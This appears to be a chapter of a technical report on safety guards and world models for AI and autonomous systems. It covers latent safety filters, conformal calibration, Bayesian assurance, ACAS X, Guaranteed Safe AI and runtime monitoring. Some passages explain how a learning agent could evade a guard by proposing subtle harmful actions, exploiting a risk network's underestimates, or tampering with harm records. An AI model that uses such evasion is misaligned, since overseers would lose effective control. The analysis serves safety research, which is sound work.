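A model's error is hardest to bound in situations missing from its training data, where its predictions may still look ordinary. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car that has to avoid two zones. For one zone, the training data had no images of the car entering. When the model simulated a drive into that zone, its next image showed that the car had jumped to a safe place, so a guard relying on this prediction would approve the drive.

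The guard has to check whether the model was trained on enough examples of the given action in the given state. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar is not enough, because the model tends to predict familiar states even in unfamiliar situations. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a guard with this check accepted 44 per cent of the unsafe states.

Seo and colleagues answer that question with an ensemble, five to ten small networks trained on the same data to predict the next state but started from different random settings. The networks tend to disagree more where the data are sparser.

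Each network predicts a range of outcomes, so comparing the ranges can distinguish gaps in the networks' training from ordinary randomness. If all five networks predict that a block will slide between 0 and 2 centimetres, the outcome is uncertain but the predictions agree. If one predicts that the block will stay put, another that it will slide left and a third that it will fall, the networks have not been trained on enough similar cases. Seo and colleagues measure this disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the uncertainty of the pooled predictions minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. It is zero in the first case and high in the second.

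Any predicted step with too much disagreement then counts as a failure, like a collision or a falling tower. Like the guard of Pandya and colleagues, this one learns how close each action will bring the system to failure, but it learns this inside its own world model. It can therefore steer the system away before it reaches an unfamiliar state with no known safe way out. If even the fallback action produces too much disagreement, the system halts.

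The researchers tested this on a robot arm that pulls a block out of a Jenga tower and places it on top. They trained the model on 720 recorded runs, of which 90 ended in failure, and then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with a guard that ignored disagreement, and in 8 per cent with the new guard. The new guard overrode 19 per cent of the actions, compared with 8 per cent for the other guard. This is a large difference on a real robot, but a recorded sequence can't respond to the guard, so the test is more like guarding against a careless operator than against an agent that searches for a way past the guard.

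A simulated task, in which an arm removes the middle block from a stack of three, also shows how the guards affected the work. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Guard | Completed safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uses disagreement only | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Does not separate disagreement from randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

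The last guard had slightly fewer failures than the one that used only disagreement, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Ordinary randomness triggered many of its interventions, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty allowed considerably more tasks to be finished with a margin in place.

### Conformal calibration and its limits

To use disagreement in this way, the builder has to decide how much is too much. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses the ranking of past results to limit how often a future result will exceed a threshold. For the Jenga task, they used 30 recorded runs that they had kept out of the training data:

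1. For each run, they found the level that disagreement stayed at or below in 90 per cent of the steps.
2. They sorted the 30 levels from lowest to highest.
3. They took the 28th as the threshold.

If a new run comes from the same source as the other 30, its level is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold, which statisticians call the coverage, is therefore at least 28 in 31, or just over 90 per cent. The argument does not assume a bell curve or an accurate model, which explains much of the method's appeal.

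The figure is an average over all the sets of 30 runs that the researchers might have recorded. About one in 20 such sets produces a threshold with a real coverage of 80 per cent or less. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

Seo and colleagues calibrated their threshold on familiar runs, since by definition they had no examples of unfamiliar ones. The coverage therefore limits how often the guard mistakes familiar steps for unfamiliar ones, which is a kind of false alarm, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar steps the guard will miss. They describe their assurance as covering one component and not the whole system, and they point out that a model can also be wrong in familiar situations.

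To limit false-safe verdicts, the builder has to calibrate on harmful cases. For example, the builder could use the model to score the risk of 30 harmful actions, then have the guard block every action that scores at least as high as the third-lowest of those scores. The guard would then catch a new harmful action from the same source at least 90 per cent of the time.

The condition "from the same source" is hard to meet because the guard changes which actions a learning agent proposes. If an unguarded agent proposes 100 harmful actions, 95 obvious and 5 subtle, a threshold that catches only the obvious ones has 95 per cent coverage. Once the guard is running, the agent gains nothing from the obvious actions and stops proposing them. The remaining harmful proposals are all subtle, so the guard catches none of them, even though its model and threshold have not changed.

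Coverage can fail even if the agent never learns, because when the guard intervenes, its fallback takes the system to states that an unguarded system would seldom have reached. A robot that keeps proposing actions its guard blocks may spend most of its time at the edge of the safe set, which the calibration runs rarely visited.

Recalibrating on data from the guarded system helps, but the new threshold again changes which states the system visits. To avoid this, the builder can freeze the agent, the model and the threshold, run them together under the intended conditions, and measure the errors on these new runs. The resulting estimate applies only to that combination, so the builder has to repeat the measurement after any update to the agent, even if the guard stays the same.

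### What a margin costs

Seo and colleagues also moved their calibrated threshold up and down to see how much it mattered. These are the results for the simulated car when its training data contained no failures:

| Disagreement threshold | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 3% | 15% |
| Calibrated value | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 56% | 1% |

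Lowering the threshold more than doubled the share of safe states that the guard rejected, and the guard avoided only a few more unsafe states. Raising the threshold by the same amount made the guard accept more than half of the unsafe states. A builder unsure of the right threshold therefore has good reason to choose a lower, stricter one here, if the system can do its job with the extra false alarms.

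Not every system can tolerate false alarms. When a different agent performed the block task, the guard cut failures from 44 to 15 per cent, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 4 to 28 per cent. An unfinished run wastes a little time for a robot on a bench, but a false alarm on a motorway can itself cause a crash.

Better data can reduce the need for a margin. In another test with the simulated car, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 expert runs, none of which ended in failure, and added randomly driven runs, some of which did. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the guard classified correctly. With no random runs, the guard that used disagreement scored 84 per cent, and the guard that ignored it scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With 500 random runs, both scored 97 per cent. Disagreement was most useful when the data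 lacked examples of failure, which are easy to collect in a simulation.

The error estimate that sets the margin is also a model and can be wrong. An ensemble's networks learn from the same data and may all make the same mistake. When they do, they agree with each other, and the guard does not widen the margin. Seo and colleagues add that their ensemble is separate from the world model and may not capture that model's real uncertainty.

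A builder can test an error estimate on fresh data by counting how often the real outcome falls outside the predicted range. This works well for ranges that should fail one time in 20, but confirming that a range fails no more than one time in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Even a successful test covers only the conditions in which it was run. For example, a Gaussian process might predict a car's stopping distance from its speed, using thousands of examples from dry roads. On ice, its standard deviation stays small because the training data covers the car's speed and the state of the road isn't an input. The guard therefore requires no more room than it would on a dry road.

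## Judging whether the model itself can be assured

Whoever approves a guard has to ask what evidence supports the claimed bound on its model's error, and whether that kind of evidence could ever justify such a strong claim.

### How much testing a strong claim needs

As calculated earlier, testing alone can show that a model's errors add less than one in a million to the risk over 20 steps only if there are about 60 million independent trials for each state and action, all without a failure. A failure is an outcome that is impossible according to the model. A model with an error of 5 in 100 million at each step, the most this limit allows, would have a 5 per cent chance of passing that many trials by luck.

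A guard that checks ten actions a second makes 60 million checks in 69 days, but consecutive checks are far from independent. For example, an hour on a dry road produces 36,000 checks but almost no information about ice. The builder would also have to repeat the trials for every state and action, or argue that some of them behave alike.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty in hours of operation. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50–50 chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Testing for a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours would take more than a century, even with 1,000 copies running at once.

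They add that, besides running enough tests, testers have to draw the cases at random from the conditions of real use, in the right proportions, and the test equipment has to reproduce the real environment. The procedure that decides whether a test passed must also be correct. For a guard's model, this means finding out independently what happened. If a car's sensors miss a pedestrian, testers who rely on the same sensors to record the outcome will count the test as a success.

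### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft makers can support claims of one failure in a billion hours because they have already examined how engineers designed and built the system, which gives them reasons to believe it has few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby combine such reasons with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10*n*.

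Nobody knows how often a faulty system would fail, so the method treats the remaining 5 per cent conservatively by assuming the worst-case failure rate, which is low enough for the fault to go unnoticed in testing and high enough for it to appear in service. If a faulty system fails at a constant rate, the worst case for the next 10*n* hours is a fault with a 22 per cent chance of appearing during the tests and a 91 per cent chance of appearing in the 10*n* hours afterwards. The table gives the worst-case results for different levels of prior confidence, after *n* hours of testing without a failure.

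| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Chance of no failure in the next *n* hours | Chance of no failure in the next 10*n* hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 94.4% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |

Most of the confidence in the last column was there before the tests began. Engineers who are 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults already expect at least a 95 per cent chance of failure-free operation, and the tests raise that figure to 96.4 per cent. A reviewer should therefore examine the argument for the prior at least as closely as the test results.

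Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the initial testing further through staged deployment, which they call bootstrapping. A fleet may run for a billion hours over its lifetime, but the few systems in service in the first year might run for only 100,000. With the prior confidence above, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that first year, and ten copies can complete them in six weeks. If the year passes without a failure, those 100,000 hours of operation support a larger fleet the next year, and so on.

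Koopman has criticised staged deployment when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. They concede his point that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so the builder must account for changes such as a software update or new traffic conditions before counting earlier hours of operation as evidence.

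To use this method for a guard's model, the builder must define "no faults". A model that predicts exact probabilities is almost certainly slightly wrong, so nobody could be 95 per cent confident that it is faultless. But a conservative model is faultless if the real values stay within its limits, and an engineer might reasonably be 95 per cent confident of a limit such as the highest inflow to the water tank.

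Developers of a learned model have no such independent reason for confidence because, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, nobody can yet understand the model well enough. They can rely only on testing, so they need the 60 million trials.

### ACAS X: checking one model against another

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions between large aircraft, is an example of what reviewers can do with a model that people wrote down. It advises pilots to change or limit their rate of climb or descent. Because the pilot remains in control, ACAS X is not strictly a guard, but it also has to predict whether a manoeuvre will end in a collision. Its designers computed the advice in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and stored the results in a large table of scores.

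Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked this advice against a second model in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. The second model uses equations for the continuous motion of the two aircraft and discrete steps for each new piece of advice and the pilot's response. They used a theorem prover to determine the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe. They could then look up what the real system advises in those situations.

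The researchers proved that the advice was safe in some parts of the table, but in others ACAS X gave advice that their theorem did not classify as safe. This can reveal a real danger, but it does not prove that a collision would follow. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that the first version of the theorem counts advice as safe only if the pilot will never need further advice. The real system can correct itself a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* therefore extends the method to later advice, which helps to separate dangerous entries in the table from ones that are merely incomplete.

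The researchers also had to make the safe region understandable and quick to compute. One version of their formula states directly that the two aircraft must be far enough apart at every future moment. This version is clear and simplifies the proof, but *Refactoring-as-Propositions* notes that it is too slow to evaluate on a real aircraft. A second formula describes the same region in a form that a computer can check quickly. Once someone has proved the two equivalent, the aircraft can use the second formula while reviewers read the first.

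The proof still depends on the pilot following the advice correctly and reacting within an assumed time. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. A pilot who reacts three seconds later than assumed will be 75 feet lower than the model predicts once the aircraft is climbing at that rate. If the proof left only 50 feet to spare, its conclusion no longer holds. A theorem prover can't supply evidence about reaction times, so that evidence has to come from pilots.

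The guarantee also depends on what the model assumes about the other aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. This is closer to the conservative models used for shields, and the resulting guarantee covers more of what another pilot might do.

Checking one model against another works best when different people built the two by different methods. A mistake in computing the score table is unlikely to reappear in a set of equations of motion. But if both models use the same assumed reaction time, they can give matching results everywhere and both be wrong about a pilot who reacts more slowly.

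### Guaranteed Safe AI and the objection from the real world

Two aircraft in an otherwise empty sky make a small world. Whether anyone can build an assured model of a city, a company or the internet is much more controversial. The most ambitious proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to carry a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee rests on three components:

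- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model must cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should be conservative. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building such a model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

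| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, tested by whether it gives enough weight to particular models written by people |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
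| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The language models that predict risk for today's software agents would be at Level 1. Level 5 suits only specifications that don't depend on the surroundings, such as a rule that a controller never requests more than 12 volts. A system can combine levels, for example by using a verified model of its own machinery and a weaker model of the people around it.

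A proof about a world model does not establish what will happen if the real world departs from that model. Some results in learning theory seem less exposed to this problem because they hold for any source of data, but they still assume that the source is the same in training and in use. That assumption fails, for example, if a driving model is trained on data from dry roads and then used when the roads freeze.

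Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the AI safe in the model for *n* steps, then the AI is safe in reality for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is almost the same limit as the *H* × *e* bound, and somebody still has to establish ε, so the testing burden remains.

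They also argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models could exist, but the AI's own model might be as opaque as the rest of the AI, in which case no reviewer could audit it. The argument also doesn't cover accidents in which an AI does harm because it predicted badly.

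Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. A reviewer can examine a stated assumption more easily than a hidden one, so a guard with an explicit model is better than one without, but either could still be inadequate for a given risk.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring safety under all of them. This is the same conservative approach as in the water tank example, and it has the same drawback. A guard for an email agent might have to allow for a recipient misusing anything in a message. It would then block nearly every message unless its designer could justify ruling out some behaviour.

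Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics could not by itself determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. A guard with an excellent domain model therefore still needs a correct local model.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative

Bloomfield and Rushby's report on assurance calls proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. They give more detailed reasons in a separate conference paper. Traditional safety engineering, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe it, has eight steps:

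1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system should do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Write the safety requirements.
5. Validate these requirements, by showing that they deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Combine the evidence into an overall argument that the system is safe.

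Guaranteed Safe AI covers steps 1, 4 and 7. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the other steps may be implicit. But they regard hazard analysis, validation and the overall argument as the most important and difficult parts of the process, and the most likely to fail.

Aviation supports their view. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced all accidents in which the aircraft failed to faults in the validation of requirements. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer had not dealt properly with the possibility that a single faulty sensor could trigger the automatic system MCAS. A proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes, because the requirements did not deal with this hazard.

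The same mistake could occur in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every effect that matters to safety, but a builder also needs hazard analysis to find those effects. Without it, a verifier could prove a delivery robot safe in a world model that omits forklifts, and nothing in the proof would reveal the omission.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of Safeguarded AI, an associated programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared. The criticism dates from 2024 and concerns the programme's design, so it does not settle what later work could achieve. To answer it, the programme would have to produce a model of a reasonably open environment, with the hazard analysis and evidence that connect the model to the real world.

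### Weighing many candidate models

Since nobody knows which model of the world is right, a guard could use many at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when this gives a valid bound on the risk of harm. Each candidate model, which they call a theory, starts with a weight for how plausible it seems before any data arrive. It then gains or loses weight depending on how well it predicts the observations compared with the other theories. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

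Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee on which one unknown member is right. If the members vote and the right one is outvoted, the committee can approve a harmful action. Relying instead on whichever member predicts the greatest risk would never understate the danger, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. The guard therefore needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to count.

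Suppose three theories started with equal weight, and the evidence so far has changed the weights as follows:

| Theory | Present weight | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average of the risks is 0.68 per cent, so a guard with a threshold of 3 per cent would approve the action. If theory C is true, the real risk is 50 per cent.

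Bengio and colleagues propose ranking the theories by weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guard then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. The choice of α relies on a mathematical result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight. If α is smaller than this product, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept and the guard does not understate the risk.

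In the example, each theory started with a weight of one third. If the builder accepts a 1 per cent chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.0033. Theory C's share of 0.01 is above that, so it stays on the list and the guard blocks the action. If the builder accepts a 5 per cent chance, α can be 0.016. Theory C then drops out, and the highest remaining risk is 1 per cent, so the guard approves the action.

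The result requires the true theory to be one of the candidates and to start with a weight above zero. The set of candidates can be infinite, as long as it is countable, meaning its theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The builder also needs a lower limit on the true theory's starting weight, without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally weighted theories and a 1 per cent chance of failure, α must be below one in 100 million. Almost any theory that the data have not thoroughly refuted then stays on the list, which makes the guard very cautious.

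If the true theory is not among those the model considers, the bound can fail without warning, and more data may only make the guard more confident in the wrong theory that best fits the data. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the world instead of one complete and correct theory.

When the observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, the weight of the true theory approaches 100 per cent as they accumulate. After enough observations, the guard can pick the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, and that theory will not understate the risk. But the proof only establishes that some sufficient number of observations exists. A builder needs further assumptions to know whether a particular number, such as a million, is enough.

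### What happened when researchers tried the rule

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards in a small game. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and each action brings a reward that depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values. If a reward is too high, the game "explodes" and ends, which represents a conflict between profit and safety. The hidden values allow 1,024 possible theories, and the true one is always among them, so the game meets the proof's main condition by design.

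With a very small α, the guard rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom caused an explosion but earned little reward. With an α near 1, the guard seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guard performed much like one that simply averages the theories, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes more.

Another of their measurements shows why a single figure is not enough to judge such a guard. With a large α, the guard's estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions with a true 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk. The overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions. As with recall, a reviewer has to look at the harmful cases separately.

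The data can also be misleading about harm itself. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the recording fails, the data start to favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list until the first failure. A guard could then avoid actions that tamper with the records, provided the theory about real harm predicts that tampering is harmful.

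A real guard could not calculate all these weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with a neural network, and they acknowledge that its errors would need a separate correction. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Validating a verified model in a new place

Even a well-supported model describes only the place where its data came from. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to check whether a safety guarantee still applies somewhere else. Their method deals with errors in perception, which belong to the local model, and assumes that the equations of motion and the controller are known.

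The researchers first measure how often perception reports each possible position when the system is actually at a given one. They turn these frequencies into intervals, as in the drone example with counts of gusts, and a verification program computes the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. In the new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate how likely the new probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals. The result is a guarantee with two parts, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

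In a simulation, an agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The verified model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58 per cent. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each of four tests, and the calculated confidence that the model fitted the environment was 65 to 78 per cent. The researchers then shifted the position estimates by 2.45 to 3 units in ten cases. The success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence fell to zero in every case.

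The method therefore recognised large changes very well. Peper and colleagues left smaller shifts out of the comparison because they could not tell for certain whether the old model still covered them. Those shifts are the difficult cases for a reviewer, since a moderate change in lighting or weather is easier to overlook than a complete failure of perception.

The confidence figure may also be too high for the system as a whole. Peper and colleagues divided the space into tiles, calculated a figure for each and reported the median, because tiles with little data gave unstable results. But a guarantee for the whole system needs the model to fit in every tile that matters, and the probability of that cannot be higher than the figure for the worst of these tiles. Up to half of the tiles can have a figure below the median, and they may include the ones next to the barrier.

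The verified success rate also depends on the size of the tiles. In another comparison, it rose from 3.6 per cent with tiles one unit wide to more than 99.9 per cent with tiles half as wide. A safe system can therefore get a low guarantee because its model is too coarse. Finer tiles need more data and computing time, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's most obvious limitation. Even their two-dimensional example required about 16,000 transitions between states.

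### Models that an agent learns and verifies as it goes

Some researchers want the agent to update its model, and the evidence for it, during operation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes "verifiable world models", which an agent learns from experience and a verification program can analyse. Each part of the model would come with an estimate of its error. When the agent enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a short program, the verifier would check it, and the agent would revise it after further experience.

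Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that learns its job in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut that looks faster. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data.

This is a research agenda, and Delgrange presents no experiment that demonstrates the whole system. Delgrange notes that existing estimates of a learned model's error often assume fixed data or complete exploration. A robot in a changing warehouse can't count on either. A newly written program that left out the forklifts would still pass the verifier's check.

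Zou adds that engineers often record the assumptions and operating limits behind a safety claim outside the world model, and may record them differently in the simulator, the monitor and the safety argument. In June 2026, Zou announced structural causal world models, an approach intended to support reasoning about safety from the first requirements to operation. If it works, a reviewer could trace a claim such as "safe in light rain" to the assumptions about sensors and brakes that support it.

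### Predictive processing as a route to assured perception

All of these proposals still need a correct picture of the present situation. Perception software usually takes the latest sensor data and infers what caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby find it more attractive to work in the opposite direction, through predictive processing. The system uses its local model to predict what the sensors will report next, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual data. Predictive processing is also a theory of how human perception works.

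This gives the system a continuous measure of how well its local model fits. It also offers a principled way to combine several kinds of sensor, because they all help correct the same model. Small errors lead to small adjustments. A large error is a "surprise", which a slower process with more general knowledge tries to explain. For example, if a car ahead suddenly disappears from view, the slower process might conclude that a white truck, undetected against a bright sky, is hiding it. It would then add the truck to the local model and change lanes as a precaution.

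Such a system might have helped in the Uber crash, because it would have treated each mismatch between the woman's predicted and observed movement as evidence against the local model.

Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless think this design can justify only modest confidence, because it still relies on learned components. They would use it to reduce how often a simpler, assured emergency system has to intervene, and base the strong safety claim on that system. Some dangerous mistakes also go undetected because they produce only small prediction errors. A block of concrete that looks like a cardboard box will keep looking like one as the car approaches, so every prediction about the next image can be correct until the car hits it.

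## Checking in operation that the model still fits

Any guard can use prediction errors as evidence about its model. After each action, it compares the actual outcome with those its model allowed and switches to its fallback if there is no match. This tests one premise of the earlier proof, that the domain model always lists the state that actually follows an action. Engineers can argue for that premise in advance, but only readings in operation can show whether it holds on this road today.

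### From a proved model to a runtime check

A check that watches for the harm itself can detect it too late to prevent it. Suppose a self-driving car must always stay at least 1 foot from other cars. If the check waits until the gap has shrunk to 1 foot, the car can no longer stop in time, and its motion can't be undone the way some software steps can. The check has to fail while a safe response is still possible, and working out when that is takes a model.

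Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, present a method for deriving such checks by mathematical proof:

1. Engineers write a model that contains the choices open to the controller and the equations for the physical motion that follows.
2. Using a theorem prover, they prove that every run of the model stays safe if it starts in a permitted state.
3. The theorem prover converts the model into a formula about two sets of readings, one from before a step and one from after it. The formula is true only if the model could have led from the first set to the second.
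4. In operation, the guard puts its readings into the formula. If the formula is true, the safety proof applies to that step. If it is false, the guard starts the fallback.

The hard computation happens before the system runs, so the guard only has to do arithmetic. An engineer who writes a check by hand can easily forget an assumption that the proof needs, and deriving the formula from the model also protects against this common mistake.

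Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank as their example. At regular intervals, the controller sets the net flow *f*, which is positive when the tank is filling. If *x* is the present level, *m* the highest safe level and *T* the longest time between two decisions, the check on the controller's choice is:

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*) / *T*

The outcome check requires that, after a time *t* no longer than *T*, the level equals *x* + *f* × *t*.

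Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 99.5 litres and the controller decides once a second. The guard rejects a net inflow of 0.8 litres a second, which would raise the level to 100.3, and accepts 0.4. The level should then be 99.9 litres one second later. If the gauge reads 100.1 instead, the outcome check detects the mismatch, but the tank has already overflowed. At 50 litres, the check would have detected the same fault as a rise of 0.6 litres instead of 0.4, while the tank still had plenty of room.

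### What a failed check allows the guard to promise

The two checks have different guarantees, which Mitsch and Platzer (2018) state as separate theorems in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*.

| | Check on the action | Check on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before the action takes effect | After the next readings arrive |
| What a failure means | The controller chose something the proved model does not permit | The physical world did something the model does not permit |
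| What the guard can do | Replace the action | Start the fallback from wherever the system now is |
| Guarantee after a failure | The system stays in the safe set, if the physics follows the model | None, unless the designer knows a limit on how far reality can depart from the model |

The guard replaces a rejected action before it has any physical effect, so there is nothing to repair. The theorem about outcomes establishes only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had been running since the start of the step that went wrong, and if the physics had then followed the model. But the guard can detect the mismatch only from the readings at the end of that step, when it is too late to have run the fallback during it.

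For the guarantee to hold in practice, the designer needs a limit on the deviation and a margin large enough to cover it. In the tank example, suppose the real net flow never exceeds the chosen flow by more than 0.2 litres a second. The guard should then plan for a highest level of 99.8 litres instead of 100. If a check fails, the level is still no higher than 100 litres, and the guard can drain the tank. Without such a limit, as Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge, the fallback can only try to reduce the danger as early as possible. Their method also detects deviations only when the guard takes readings, so it might miss an overflow if the tank drained before the next reading.

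Strauss and Mitsch applied the method to the RSS driving rules by monitoring a simulation with checks derived from their formal model. In one test, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started the proper response. The check failed at that step, when braking would still have prevented a crash, but the researchers let the faulty controller continue, and the cars collided. The failed check also showed which condition of the model the controller had broken.

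The same set-up can reveal a mistake in a model that nobody has proved safe. If the simulated cars collide and no check has failed, the model permitted every step, so it permits a crash. But because the simulated cars moved according to the motion equations of RSS, the test could expose a bad controller or a bad rule, but not a false assumption about real brakes.

The mathematical formulas also have to be translated into machine code, and a mistake in the translation would undermine the proof. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, generated the code with a chain of theorem provers and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. Because the software is proved correct, the runtime checks only have to test whether the physical surroundings behave as modelled.

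### Why a mismatch need not mean danger

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives an example of a proved model that fails its checks immediately. The model describes a bouncing ball that loses no speed when it hits the ground, and the proof shows that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball fails both the check on the bounce and the check on the whole motion.

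A failed check means the proof no longer applies, which may or may not mean that harm is near. For example, a ball dropped from 1 metre hits the ground at 4.4 m/s. In the model it rebounds at the same speed, but a real ball might rebound at 3.5 m/s and rise to only 62 centimetres. The model is wrong, but the real ball still stays below its starting height.

A guard with such an exact model would start its fallback at every bounce. A conservative model avoids this by allowing any rebound speed from zero up to the speed of impact. A real ball fits that model except for air resistance, which needs its own range. When a check fails often and nothing bad follows, the builder should look for a quantity that the model fixes at a single value and replace it with a justified range. Making the alarm less sensitive instead would also hide dangerous mismatches.

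### Ground robots and the assumptions about other people

When a robot moves among people, the checks must also cover what the people do. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved four safety properties for a broad class of robot controllers and described how to turn the proofs into runtime checks.

| Property | What the proof establishes | What it assumes about obstacles |
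|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never hits a stationary obstacle | They do not move |
| Passive safety | No collision happens while the robot is moving | They never exceed a known speed |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop | They also brake at least so hard and react within a known time |
| Passive orientation safety | The robot avoids collisions within the area it is responsible for, such as its front and sides | Those outside that area are responsible for avoiding the robot |

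A robot that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs one second and half a metre to stop. If people approach at no more than 1.5 m/s, passive safety requires it to start braking when someone is 2 metres away, ignoring its reaction time. A runner approaching at 3 m/s breaks the assumption about speed. If the robot measures the runner's speed at a distance of 6 metres, it can stop well before they meet. If it measures the speed only at 2.5 metres, it will still be moving when they collide, because stopping in time requires 3.5 metres between them.

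Passive friendly safety is the stronger property, but it is harder to monitor. It requires the robot to leave an approaching vehicle enough room to stop, so it depends on assumptions about how quickly the driver reacts and how hard the vehicle brakes. A robot can measure how fast a person or vehicle approaches, but it can observe the driver's reaction and braking only as they happen, so it usually cannot check these two assumptions in time.

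### Allowing for inexact sensors

The tank check needed an exact level, which no real gauge can give, so Mitsch and Platzer extended the method to sensors whose error never exceeds a known limit. The check now passes if some true values within that limit of the two readings would fit the model. But the controller must then choose actions that are safe for every true value within the limit of the reading, much as the earlier proof required safety in every state on the local model's list.

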